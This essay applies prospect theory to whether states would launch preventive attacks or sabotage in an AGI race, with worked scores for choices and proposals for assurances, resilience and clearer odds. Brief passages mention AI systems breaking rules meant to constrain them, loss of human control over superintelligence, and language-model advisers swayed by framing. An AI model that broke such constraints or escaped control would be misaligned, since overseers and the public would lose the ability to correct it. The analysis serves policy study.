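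The losses under certain decline depend on the expected shift in power and the inevitability of conflict, while the chances and losses under risky war depend on the effectiveness and cost of an attack. In this framework, leaders are most likely to attack if they expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last. Slow diffusion of AI through the economy and armed forces makes an attack less likely, because it gives a lagging state time to catch up.

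Burdette and Demelash say that leaders might gamble on war only if they believed that a rival's AGI would put them permanently at the mercy of an enemy bent on their destruction, that force could prevent this, and that the fighting would not grow into a general war that destroyed them anyway. A leader who takes nuclear escalation seriously does not hold the last belief. In their framework, neglect of a small nuclear risk is therefore an important part of the route to war, although they do not use prospect theory.

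Burdette and Demelash consider three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, a conclusion they keep in the revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. This is a reason not to consider only the lagging state. A state with a monopoly can also expect to decline as others catch up, and it would attack from a position of strength.

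Prospect theory may also explain the difference. A state that already has AGI can treat its monopoly as the status quo and the end of the monopoly as a loss. A state that is behind, but whose rival has not yet built AGI, has only a forecast of loss. Burdette and Demelash's result does not test this explanation, because a leader who weighted every probability correctly might also attack when the rival was still weak.

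Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a lagging state would fight. Superintelligence is still only theoretical, so officials may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over an activity that looks harmless. These reasons affect different steps of the method. Officials who do not believe in superintelligence will not see decline as certain, while doubts about cyberattacks and fear of nuclear retaliation make the gamble look worse.

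They accept, however, that states might risk nuclear war rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy chose a blockade and then a bargain, which makes the precedent less alarming. It is evidence that a frightened government would take risks, but also that it would look for an option short of war.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

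Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states would sabotage a rival's bid for dominance before it succeeded. They call the result *mutual assured AI malfunction*, and the threat of sabotage is supposed to deter either side from racing ahead alone. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assess this idea as an analogue of nuclear mutual assured destruction.

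Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three claims and gives a rough probability for each, assuming the earlier ones hold.

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 percent).
2. China then takes action that delays American AI development by at least six months (about 60 percent).
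3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent).

Multiplied together, these give about 25 percent. The result is sensitive to small changes in the estimates. It would be 15 percent if each were ten points lower and 39 percent if each were ten points higher. The first two claims alone give a 42 percent chance of successful sabotage. This figure isn't directly comparable to Burdette and Demelash's low probability of war, because Delaney's estimate includes cyberattacks that never lead to fighting.

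The second claim depends on how certain the decline looks. AI has no clear line comparable to the use of a nuclear weapon, so a leading state could keep expanding its projects without ever taking a step large enough to provoke an attack. Delaney answers that ambiguity can also deter, and that a lagging state could show where its limits are by starting with minor sabotage. Both replies assume that the lagging state's leaders agree on when the danger has become intolerable. Japan's leaders were divided in 1941, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

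The motive for sabotage can also be weakest when sabotage would be most useful. If the gap is three months, a six-month delay could put the lagging state in front, but its leaders have little reason to think decline is certain when the gap is so small. If the gap is so large that decline looks certain, a six-month delay may not close it. Sabotage makes most sense with a medium-sized gap, or when leaders expect a small gap to widen very soon.

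The certainty effect also makes the third claim less likely. Leaders of the state that is ahead may already regard future dominance as theirs. Complying with a demand to stop would then mean a sure loss, while defying it would leave a chance of losing nothing. Delaney expects the American public to care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance, but notes that hawks might call any concession weakness. The outcome depends on whether leaders see a joint slowdown as giving something up or as keeping what they have.

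*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from RAND's initiative on the geopolitics of AGI, rejects using threats of preventive war to control AI and argues for mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Delaney's estimates help explain the objection. They imply a 40 percent chance that the United States does not back down even if Chinese sabotage causes a delay.

### Calculating the choice

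This example adapts the earlier one to a lagging state that is considering a strike. Decline is still a loss of 100. The strike has a 25 percent chance of preventing decline with no net loss. If the strike fails, the state loses 40 from the fighting, plus another 100 if decline would have come anyway. The table uses the 1992 formulas and leaves out nuclear risk for the moment. A lower score is better.

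| Chance of decline, as the leader sees it | Accept | Strike | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 57.5 | 48.5 | Strike |
| 95% | 48.9 | 47.0 | Strike |
| 90% | 44.6 | 45.5 | Accept |
| 70% | 33.8 | 40.4 | Accept |

The leader's preference switches from striking to accepting decline when the chance of decline falls to about 92 percent. Lowering that chance from 100 to 90 percent reduces the score for acceptance by more than a fifth, because the loss is no longer certain, but reduces the score for a strike by only 6 percent. Acceptance has the lower average loss in every row, so a leader who compared only average losses would never strike.

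Very few forecasts about AI deserve 92 percent confidence. Under these assumptions, the choice to attack would therefore depend on a leader treating the forecast as more certain than it is, and an analyst should look for evidence of this in the records. But if a strike had a much better chance of success, or decline were far worse than the losses from fighting, a leader could prefer to strike even while doubting that decline would come.

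Nuclear risk narrows the range further. When decline is certain, a leader who overweights the danger accepts a risk of up to about 1 in 560, as in the earlier example. At a 95 percent chance of decline, the limit falls to about 1 in 5,000, although experiments offer little guidance on probabilities that small. A leader who thinks a strike on a nuclear power has even a 1 percent chance of leading to nuclear war, and doesn't ignore that chance, would accept decline in every row.

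### A model of racing towards catastrophe

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a gloomier result about racing. Two players are competing to deploy AGI. The one that deploys first pays a cost I and, if the system is safe, wins a prize worth V, less a share S that goes to the other player. The probability that the system is safe is π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If the system is unsafe, both players suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D. Their expected payoffs are:

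Going first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Going second: SπV − (1 − π)D

Each player goes first if the first payoff is larger. The term (1 − π)D appears in both payoffs and cancels, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect the choice. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of cases in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so.

Suppose there is an even chance that the system is safe, the prize is worth 200 and second place is worth nothing. Deploying reduces a player's payoff by 10, and a catastrophe reduces each player's payoff by 1,000. The expected payoff is 100 − 500 − 10 = −410 for going first and −500 for going second. Each player therefore prefers to deploy, although both would be better off if neither did. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the payoffs would be −910 and −1,000, and going first would still be better by 90.

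The catastrophe cancels even if second place is worth something. If second place brought 40 percent of the prize, the catastrophe would still appear in both payoffs, and going first would still be better, though only by 10. Sharing the prize makes players wait until AGI is more valuable. In the example, they deploy only if the prize exceeds 20 when the winner takes everything, or 100 when the loser gets 40 percent.

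The catastrophe cancels out of the comparison because the model assumes that if one player waits, the other will certainly deploy, with the same chance of disaster. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability q when this player waits, and that nothing happens if neither deploys. Waiting then has an expected payoff of −500 × q, and going first is better only if q is above 82 percent. If the catastrophe is a loss of 2,000 instead, q has to be above 91 percent. A worse catastrophe now deters deployment, because waiting offers some chance of avoiding it.

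Tan contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that waits survives and a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. In the example's terms, q is zero in the standoff and 100 percent in the AGI race. Real rivals are probably somewhere in between. In the example, a leader who thinks the rival is 80 percent likely to deploy should wait, but one who rounds this up to certainty will deploy. Tan's model does not predict this error, because its players are risk-neutral and weight probabilities correctly, but it does show how much damage the error could do.

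Tan also writes that nations will prefer a slim chance of survival to the "certain doom" of the follower. The payoffs do not include this doom. If the rival's system is safe and second place is worth nothing, the follower's payoff is zero, the same as if the race had never happened. Subtracting a loss of sovereignty from that payoff would make players deploy even earlier. But the follower would lose sovereignty only if the rival deployed its system, the system was safe and the rival used it to dominate, so treating the loss as certain would again mean ignoring these conditions.

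The assumption that both players are equally careful also matters. If each believes its own safety work is better, waiting seems to increase the danger. Suppose a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000, and a player gives its own system a 60 percent chance of being safe and the rival's 50 percent. That player expects to lose 100 less if it goes first than if the rival does. Both players can believe their own system is safer, although at most one can be right. When both do, a worse catastrophe speeds up the race because it gives each a stronger reason to go first.

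Other models leave more room for restraint. Tan reports that RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* found that cooperation could be stable if the harm from the shared risk exceeded the advantage of being first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since the RAND model describes players who have not yet started to race. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding cumulative dangers such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. The disagreement is largely about whether a state that holds back can expect its rival to do the same.

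### Nuclear war and loss of control

A lagging state faces two possible catastrophes, nuclear war and loss of human control over AI. Leaders can ignore or overweight either one, and the combination affects their choice between decline and war.

| | Overweights nuclear war | Ignores nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| **Overweights loss of control** | Acceptance or a negotiated slowdown | An attack to stop the rival's dangerous project |
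| **Ignores loss of control** | A faster race, with less safety work | Racing, sabotage and possibly war |

A leader who overweights only the nuclear danger might see racing as the cautious choice, since it avoids attacking a nuclear power. One who overweights only loss of control might see a strike as a safety measure. An analyst who simply asks whether a leader is cautious will miss both cases.

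People can imagine nuclear war more easily than a lasting loss of control over AI. They have the examples of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and decades of films and exercises, whereas nobody has experienced a lasting loss of control over AI and there is no agreed picture of what it would look like. Rendall and colleagues expect officials to be complacent about this danger because superintelligence sounds like fiction, which is also why they may not start a preventive war. Leaders may come to believe in the threat of a rival's dominance before they believe in the danger from the AI itself, because a dominant rival is a more familiar kind of threat.

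Experience could also mislead governments. AI systems have already broken rules meant to constrain them, and governments can take each incident that ends without serious harm as either a warning or reassurance. Rendall and colleagues fear that apparent success in controlling AGI would lead governments to relax, as they have during the long absence of nuclear war.

The probability of losing control may not be small. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. They compare this with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Overweighting cannot explain such a choice, because the 1992 formula gives a 10 percent chance a weight of 17 percent, which should make leaders more careful.

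Suppose falling behind is a sure loss of 100, and racing has a 90 percent chance of success and a 10 percent chance of losing control of the AI. A leader who compared expected losses would race if losing control was less than ten times as bad as falling behind. Under the 1992 formulas, the leader would race only if it was less than about 7.5 times as bad. Most people would presumably consider human extinction more than ten times as bad as falling behind. Leaders who accepted a 10 percent chance of extinction would therefore have to be ignoring the danger, expecting a milder disaster, or regarding falling behind as nearly as bad.

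The lagging state's leaders might also believe that holding back would only reduce the danger, because a rival's superintelligence that escaped control would threaten their state too. The experiment on half-price insurance suggests that people undervalue partial reductions in risk, which gives these leaders a psychological reason to race in addition to the strategic one in Tan's model. They would value a credible agreement that bound both states more than the same reduction in risk achieved by acting alone.

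### Evidence about officials

The most direct test of these ideas would ask officials to choose between AI policies with stated odds, and vary whether decline was certain or only probable. Simulation exercises provide weaker evidence. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises set on the day after one country develops AGI. Participants who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted the US government to respond more aggressively and bypass its usual procedures. *Seeing the future of AI* (Axios, 2025) describes a role-playing game in which governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader.

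These results are consistent with the claim that beliefs about decline influence willingness to take risks. They do not separate the effect of certainty from the effect of the size of the loss, because someone who expects a first-mover advantage expects a loss that is both larger and more certain. Players in a game also know that their choices will hurt nobody.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Each session put 15 to 20 of them in the role of cabinet members during a simulated AI emergency. The exercises were meant to help them deal with emerging risks, so they are a better guide to how governments would respond to an incident than to how officials weigh a war against decline. None of these findings provides a decision weight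 for nuclear war or loss of control. Until researchers measure one, analysts have to rely on the general experiments and on what particular leaders have said and done.

### Language models as advisers

Leaders may increasingly ask AI systems for advice on such choices. Kenneth Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, tested language models on risky decisions and found that prospect theory often predicted what they chose. Describing a decision in terms of gains or losses affected the models' choices far more in military scenarios than in civilian ones.

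If current models behave the same way, a model could recommend restraint when an officer's summary describes what the state would keep, and force when one with the same facts describes what it would lose. The leader might take the model's advice as an independent check, even though the same wording had influenced both the leader and the model. Several advisers using the same model would make the problem worse, because their agreement would add little evidence.

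Payne's result is about framing, so it does not show that language models give extra weight to certainty or misjudge small nuclear risks. Models have also changed a great deal since 2025. Rendall and colleagues mention the hope that advanced AI might be less prone than people to errors of judgement, and this might be true of a newer model.

Staff can test this more easily with a model than with a minister, because they can give a model the same question hundreds of times without its earlier answers affecting later ones. They could describe the options once as gains and once as losses. They could also compare a sure loss of 100 with a 90 percent chance of losing 111, which has almost the same average. If the model recommends an attack much more often when the loss is sure, its advice has the same distortion that the leader needs help correcting.

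## Changing the choice through assurances, doubt about decline and clearer odds

A leading state that fears a preventive attack can try to make its lagging rival see decline as less certain or less harmful, or see an attack as less likely to succeed. An adviser inside the lagging state can try to make its leaders take the danger of nuclear escalation seriously. Each measure changes a different number in the lagging state's calculation, and some improve one number but worsen another.

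The scores below use the 1992 formulas and leave out nuclear risk unless stated otherwise. The leader prefers the option with the lower score. This section starts from the worked example, in which certain decline scores 57.5 and a war with a 25 percent chance of success scores 48.5, so the leader fights.

### Doubt about decline

If the chance of decline falls from 100 to 80 percent, its score falls from 57.5 to 38.5. The average loss is only a fifth smaller, but it feels a third smaller. A further fall from 80 to 60 percent lowers the score by only 8.7, about as much as the fall from 100 to 95 percent.

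The leader stops preferring war when the chance of decline drops below about 94.6 percent, so 5 to 6 percentage points of doubt are enough to change the choice. This assumes that a failed war brings a loss of 140 even if the decline would never have come, perhaps because defeat leaves the state weak in any case. In the earlier AI example, a failed strike brought a loss of only 40 if there would have been no decline. Striking was therefore less risky, and the threshold was about 92 percent.

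The amount of doubt needed to change the choice also depends on the other estimates. With an exponent of 1, it is less than 4 points, and with the lower exponent of 0.71, it is 8 or 9. If war had an even chance of success, it would be about 27 points. A little doubt can therefore change a close decision, but not one in which war looks much better than decline.

All of this depends on what the leader believes. Suppose the leading state publishes evidence that the chance of decline is only 80 percent. A rival leader who sees a 10 percent chance that the evidence is honest, and otherwise still regards decline as certain, puts the overall chance of decline at 98 percent and still fights. The evidence changes the decision only if the rival leader sees at least a 27 percent chance that it is honest.

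A small doubt may also disappear when the leader simplifies the problem. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that people either neglect or exaggerate the difference between high probability and certainty. They suggested that there may be a smallest amount of doubt people can take into account, a "quantum of doubt". A leader who hears "95 percent" may round it up to certainty, and the five points of doubt then have no effect. Aiming for 20 or 30 points of doubt is safer, if the evidence supports that much.

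With AI, a rival has good reasons to doubt that its decline is certain. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals, lists three things a rival might not be sure of: that AI can give a state a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use it to threaten the rival's survival. A leader who thought each of these 90 percent likely, given the ones before it, should put the chance of all three at 73 percent. Decline would then score about 35, well below war.

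Michael Mazarr, a RAND analyst, gives further reasons to doubt that decline is certain in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to reach some fields long before others. Even if AI makes discoveries quickly, people will still need time to validate them and manufacture the products. But this is a forecast, and Mazarr accepts that a single profound threshold could change how leaders see the race. Leaders could therefore lose their doubt just after a dramatic advance, which would be the worst time to lose it.

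There is little direct evidence that doubt about decline would restrain officials. The RAND exercises that Predd and colleagues describe cannot settle the question because they did not separate the certainty of a disadvantage from its size.

Doubt about decline is most convincing when the lagging state can check the evidence itself, for example by testing the leading state's released models against its own. The leading state can also preserve existing doubt by not boasting that its lead will be permanent, since such boasts make the other state's decline seem certain and an attack more attractive. Dishonestly understating the lead is also a mistake, because a lagging state that discovered the deception would have reason to discount every later assurance.

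### Promises of restraint

A leading state can also try to make a rival's decline less harmful by promising to limit the rival's losses. If a failed war would still mean a loss of 140, the leader in the example accepts decline once the loss from it falls from 100 to about 82. But if the promise would still protect the rival after a failed war, the loss from that war would be 40 more than the loss from decline, rather than a fixed 140, and the leader would accept decline only once the loss from it fell to about 57. A promise that lapses if the rival attacks is therefore more effective than an unconditional one.

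Patell and Guest use *restraint* to mean a decision by the United States not to threaten its adversaries' existence, even if AI would let it do so easily. Restraint does not require the United States to stop developing AI or share its lead. The losing state might still lose influence and markets but would keep its independence. A rival that expects to catch up later needs the promise of restraint to last only until then.

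There are two main reasons to distrust such a promise. The first is what Patell and Guest call the *power shift problem*. A penalty that would restrain the United States today might matter little to it once AI had made it far richer and stronger. The second is the *type shift problem*. A government's intentions can change, either because new leaders take office or because the same leaders grow more ambitious when domination becomes possible.

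Patell and Guest show the effect of the second problem with a simple model. Let *p* be the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive after gaining its advantage, *V* the rival's loss if that happens, and *c* the rival's loss from fighting a preventive war now. The rival's expected loss from not fighting is *pV*, so it refrains from war only if *p* is no greater than *c*/*V*. If domination would be twice as bad as war, the rival can tolerate up to a 50 percent chance that the government turns aggressive. If domination would be ten times as bad, the limit is 10 percent.

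In this model war is the sure loss and peace is the gamble, the reverse of the worked example. The rival's leaders may also overweight a small chance of betrayal. With the 1992 weights and losses felt in proportion to their size, the highest chance of betrayal they would accept falls from 10 percent to about 4 percent. A promise that is 95 percent reliable would then fail to persuade them, although it would satisfy a leader who weighted the probabilities accurately.

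A leading state can't show that its intentions are good by spending money. Suppose a preventive war would cost it 100, and dominating its rival would be worth 500 to an aggressive government but nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would pay up to 100 to prevent the war, whereas an aggressive one would pay up to 600, because it also wants the chance to dominate later. An aggressive government would therefore make any payment that a restrained one would, so the rival can't tell from the payment which kind of government it faces.

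A penalty that applies only if the government breaks its word can work better. In the example, it would have to be at least 500 to stop an aggressive government, but a restrained government would not incur it. Damage to a country's reputation is one such penalty, and Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment which found that the prospect of such damage can make assurances credible. They doubt that reputation would be enough here, since voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to punish a dominant state.

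They therefore suggest using several measures together. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their AI systems should behave. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and Congress could demand a larger role in decisions to use force. The wording of such a law would matter, because one past bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, which might not include a brief strike by AI-enabled weapons.

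More speculatively, the United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival. Nobody knows how large this material penalty would have to be to deter an attack, and a state with powerful AI might take the chips back by force.

Assurances can also frighten the people they are meant to calm. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for secret weapons programmes could suggest that AI-derived weapons are on the way. They think the benefits would probably outweigh this risk, because such rules would be only weak evidence of a decisive advantage. Their argument is plausible for a routine change, but less so for a sudden promise not to destroy a rival, which might make the rival's leaders wonder why the promise had become necessary.

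Even a sincere gesture may fail if the rival distrusts it. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) reports on a workshop held by the European Leadership Network, a think tank. Before the workshop's crisis simulation began, many participants assumed that conciliatory signals from an adversary would be deceptive. The report is qualitative, so it cannot show how common this assumption is among people in office. Still, the finding is a reason to prefer commitments that a rival can verify over declarations of goodwill.

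Verification may be possible through the chips themselves. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a secure processor, attached to an AI chip, that could prove to outsiders how the chip had been used or block certain uses. Aarne and Petrie distinguish two kinds of promise that such devices might support. A *sovereignty guarantee* lets one state pull ahead but prevents it from using AI to threaten others' independence. A *balance-of-power guarantee* keeps any state from getting too far ahead, for example by capping the size of models or giving rivals access to the best ones.

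A sovereignty guarantee makes the loss from decline smaller, while a balance-of-power guarantee makes decline less likely. The leading state would much prefer the first, which would let it keep its lead. The lagging state has reason to insist on the second, since a sovereignty guarantee covers only foreseeable dangerous technologies. By the time an unforeseen one appeared, the lagging state might be too weak to bargain. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect that it might use its remaining leverage early. If the leading state waits to make an offer until the gap is obvious, the lagging state's leaders may already be considering force.

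### Partial and complete protection

The students who refused half-price insurance valued halving a risk less than eliminating the half that remained. Kahneman and Tversky illustrate the same preference with an example from the economist Richard Zeckhauser, in which a person forced to play Russian roulette can pay to remove one bullet from a six-chamber revolver. Most people feel they would pay much more to go from one bullet to none than from four to three, even though each removal lowers the chance of death by one in six. Under the 1992 formula, removing the last bullet lowers the decision weight by 23 percentage points, compared with 11 for going from four to three.

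A promise that halves a small danger has the same weakness as the half-price policy. If it cuts the chance of a disarming attack from 2 percent to 1, the weight of that danger falls only from 6.2 to 4.0 percent. Removing the remaining 1 percent would be worth nearly twice as much to the rival. A government that gives up a lot to halve the danger may be surprised by how little gratitude it gets.

Partial assurance can work very well on a leader who is sure of decline. If a promise cuts the chance of decline from 100 to 50 percent, the weight the leader gives to decline falls by more than half, from 100 to 45 percent. Partial assurance can work poorly on a leader who fears a small chance of destruction, so the analyst needs to know which fear drives the leader before recommending what to offer.

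A leading state cannot protect a rival against every danger, but it might offer complete protection against one. Kahneman and Tversky conjectured that people would prefer insurance that fully covered theft but not fire to insurance that covered a random share of all losses, even if the overall chance of an uninsured loss was the same. If this holds for leaders, a verified ban on systems that could disarm a rival's nuclear forces would reassure the rival's leaders more than a vague promise of general moderation.

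Narrow promises are also easier to check. Patell and Guest point out that if a weapon could fire only in response to an attack, each side might feed it false information about whether an attack had happened. A weapon that switches itself off when it enters a rival's territory only has to detect its location, which is simpler. But a complete guarantee against one weapon is of little use if the leading state can achieve the same result with another, and a leader who realises this may feel deceived.

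### Resilience

Another way to discourage an attack is to make it less likely to succeed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a RAND paper, proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways of countering rivals' AI-enabled forces. Frelinger and Mueller draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Their strategy is meant to help the United States avoid disaster whatever course the race to AGI takes and keep its long-term options open, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

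In the worked example, resilience changes the leader's choice only if it cuts the chance of a successful war roughly in half, from 25 percent to below about 12.6 percent. A cut to 15 percent raises the score for war (higher is worse) from 48.5 to 55.5, still below the 57.5 for decline. The last part of the reduction matters most, because the leader gives extra weight to a failure that looks certain. Going from a 10 percent chance of success to none adds 17 points to the score for war, compared with 7 for the fall from 25 to 15 percent.

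Resilience can lower a rival's hopes of a successful attack or raise its fear of decline, depending on what the rival was counting on. Suppose its leader puts the chance of decline at 90 percent, partly because sabotage could still slow the leading state. Accepting decline scores 44.6 and war scores 48.5 (lower is better), so the leader keeps the peace. The leading state then protects its data centres so well that the chance of a successful attack falls to 15 percent, but the rival's leader now regards decline as certain. Accepting decline now scores 57.5 and war 55.5, so the leader prefers war even though an attack is less likely to succeed.

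*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper (Jackson, 2026), argues that even modest advantages in resilience could compound into decisive competitive advantages. The argument is about coping with accidents from AI, but a rival could easily apply it to the balance of power. It might then see its opponent's better protection as one more way in which it was falling behind.

Some ways of protecting an AI project look more threatening than others. Backup power and repair teams add no new means of attack, but systems that defeat a rival's missiles or drones may look like preparation for striking first and blocking the retaliation. Frelinger and Mueller's plan includes means of countering AI-enabled forces, so how alarming it looks would depend heavily on which of those means the United States built.

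Mazarr's own proposal, *Resilient Equilibrium*, centres on resilience. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. The United States would also gather better intelligence on AI, keep investing so that it did not fall decisively behind, and prepare its society for cyberattacks and accidents. It would keep enough ability to retaliate that no attacker could expect to escape punishment.

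The pledge not to attack makes the lagging state's decline less certain, because that state can keep trying to catch up. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. Parts of the plan may also conflict with one another. American investment could widen the gap that frightens China. Patell and Guest point out that a rival would need to be confident that no secret, highly capable systems existed, which would be much harder if AI facilities were hidden and dispersed, as Mazarr suggests.

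The conflict is less serious if both sides become more resilient. A lagging state that can protect its nuclear forces, power grid and government from AI-enabled attacks has less to lose by coming second. A leading state could therefore gain from leaving these defences alone, even though it might be able to weaken them.

### Clearer odds

An adviser can also change the choice by giving a leader numerical odds. National security officials often use phrases such as "a real possibility" instead, partly because they fear that precise figures would mislead. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this fear in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, using survey experiments with national security professionals. Those who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information.

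These experiments provide some of the best evidence for any measure discussed here, because the participants came from the relevant profession. They do not show why the participants became more cautious. Seeing the numbers may have made them notice a danger they would otherwise have ignored, or simply reminded them how little they knew. The experiments were also surveys, so the participants were not making decisions about a real war.

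In the example, noticing a 2 percent risk of nuclear war is enough to turn the leader against fighting. Putting a number on the chance of decline could also help. A leader who hears "between 70 and 85 percent" instead of "inevitable" is less likely to treat the loss as certain. If the estimate is 95 percent, the adviser can add that there is a one in twenty chance that the decline never comes, and describe how that would happen, so that the leader doesn't ignore the possibility.

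When participants in the experiments estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were worst at estimating. Friedman and colleagues think training may be able to correct this. Until a minister has had such training, it seems better for someone else to prepare the estimates, preferably someone with no stake in the decision. Otherwise, the minister could become more confident in a guess at the chance of victory just by expressing it as a percentage.

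Clear odds can also make war more likely. Suppose a leader vaguely fears escalation, and an adviser then puts the chance at 1 in 1,000. That is below the break-even risk of about 1 in 560 in the example, so the leader may decide to fight. One participant in the European workshop similarly warned that an AI system's confident prediction of a low chance of conflict could tempt leaders to take more risks. An honest adviser still has to report a low estimate, but should also report how uncertain it is, since nobody can measure the chance of nuclear war to one part in a thousand.

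The workshop also tried warning participants about bias. Each group went through the same simulated nuclear crisis three times, first with ordinary intelligence and diplomacy, then with AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyberattacks added. In the third round, the software also warned participants at points where bias was likely to affect their judgement. Pogrebna and Paul give no figures on whether the warnings changed decisions, and every group had already been through the crisis twice before receiving them, so practice could explain any improvement.

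The discussions do suggest ways that good information can fail. Participants tended to accept AI advice that agreed with their expectations and set aside the rest. They also noticed that charts and confidence intervals made a forecast look credible even when nobody could see how the system had produced it. Staff can guard against this by asking leaders to write down, before they see the forecast, what result would change their minds.

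### Threats

A leading state may prefer to warn its rival that an attack would lead to nuclear war. Such a threat works by raising the probability the rival assigns to escalation, or by making the rival notice a danger it had ignored.

In the example, a leader who already takes a 2 percent nuclear risk seriously will not fight, so raising the risk to 4 percent achieves nothing. A leader who ignores the danger needs to notice it, but a harsher version of a familiar warning may not help, because the leader may dismiss it if nothing happened after earlier ones. A detailed private account of how the fighting could escalate, with an estimate of its probability, is more likely to change the decision.

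A threat can also make peace look dangerous. Suppose the leader comes to believe that there is a 2 percent chance of nuclear war whether the state attacks or not. Accepting decline then scores 104.1, and war scores lower, at 93.7. The leader prefers war because staying at peace no longer reduces the risk of nuclear war. A warning therefore needs to come with an assurance that the rival will be safe if it does not attack.

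Worst-case thinking makes this failure more likely. Participants in the European workshop said leaders might act "just in case", because failing to respond to a real attack would seem worse to them than responding to a false alarm. The participants attributed this to the leaders' heavy responsibility, which suggests that calm and experienced people could make the same mistake. A threat is especially risky during a crisis, when leaders have little time to ask what it means.

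*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases mutual assured AI malfunction on threats of sabotage. Mazarr objects that neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI facilities in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He also sees no clear point at which an attack would become justified, so each side would watch the other anxiously and might misread what it saw.

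Game theory offers some support for his concern. In the simplest model in Root's paper on the AGI race, the United States and China would have the highest economic growth if they cooperated, but sabotage is each side's better choice whatever the other does, so both sabotage. The players meet only once, so the model leaves out the fear of later retaliation and the value of a good reputation. It shows that the ability to sabotage need not produce restraint, but it does not prove that deterrence would fail between real governments.

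### The order of priority and the signs of failure

The measures below run from those that require little sacrifice and are easy to reverse to those that could start the war they are meant to prevent.

1. **Give leaders clear odds of decline and escalation.** This costs almost nothing, and it may reveal that a leader has ignored one of the dangers. Only people inside the lagging state can do it reliably, although a rival can help by explaining privately how it expects a conflict to escalate.
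2. **Protect honest doubt about decline.** A few points may be enough in a close case. The leading state can begin by not claiming that its victory is assured.
3. **Offer a narrow promise that the rival can check.** It should remove one feared danger as completely as possible, and it should lapse if the rival attacks. The leading state should offer it early, while the rival still has other ways to protect itself.
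4. **Build resilience alongside the promise.** Repairs, backups and protection against accidents should come before defences that could also support a first strike.
5. **Use new threats last.** An existing nuclear deterrent may already be enough, and any added warning should tell the rival how it can stay safe.

The order would change if an attack were imminent. A promise that takes years to verify would then be useless, and a private warning with an immediate assurance might be the best option left. More deterrence and less reassurance would also be needed if the leader wanted war for conquest and did not fear decline.

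Patell and Guest point out that a government may not know whether a rival believes its assurance until it is too late. They recommend regular diplomatic contact, partly to find out whether the rival believes the assurance and whether it is considering preventive action. The table lists signs to look for in those contacts, in intelligence reports and, for the first row, in a government's own meetings.

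| Measure | Sign that it is backfiring | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer odds | Ministers quote a low estimate of escalation as permission to act, or become more confident in figures they produced themselves | Show how uncertain the estimate is and get a second one from people outside the decision |
| Doubt about decline | The rival calls evidence of a small lead a deception, or increases sabotage because the gap now looks easy to close | Rely on evidence the rival can check, and make sabotage harder |
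| Promises of restraint | The rival asks what new weapon lies behind the promise, or answers each concession with a larger demand | Explain why the promise is being made now, and limit it to the rival's survival |
| Resilience | The rival's planners describe the new defences as cover for a first strike, or say that their last chance to attack is passing | Pause the most threatening defences and offer a guarantee that covers them |
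| Threats | The rival puts its nuclear forces on alert, or its leaders stop discussing whether to fight and start discussing when | Stop adding threats and state directly what would keep the rival safe |
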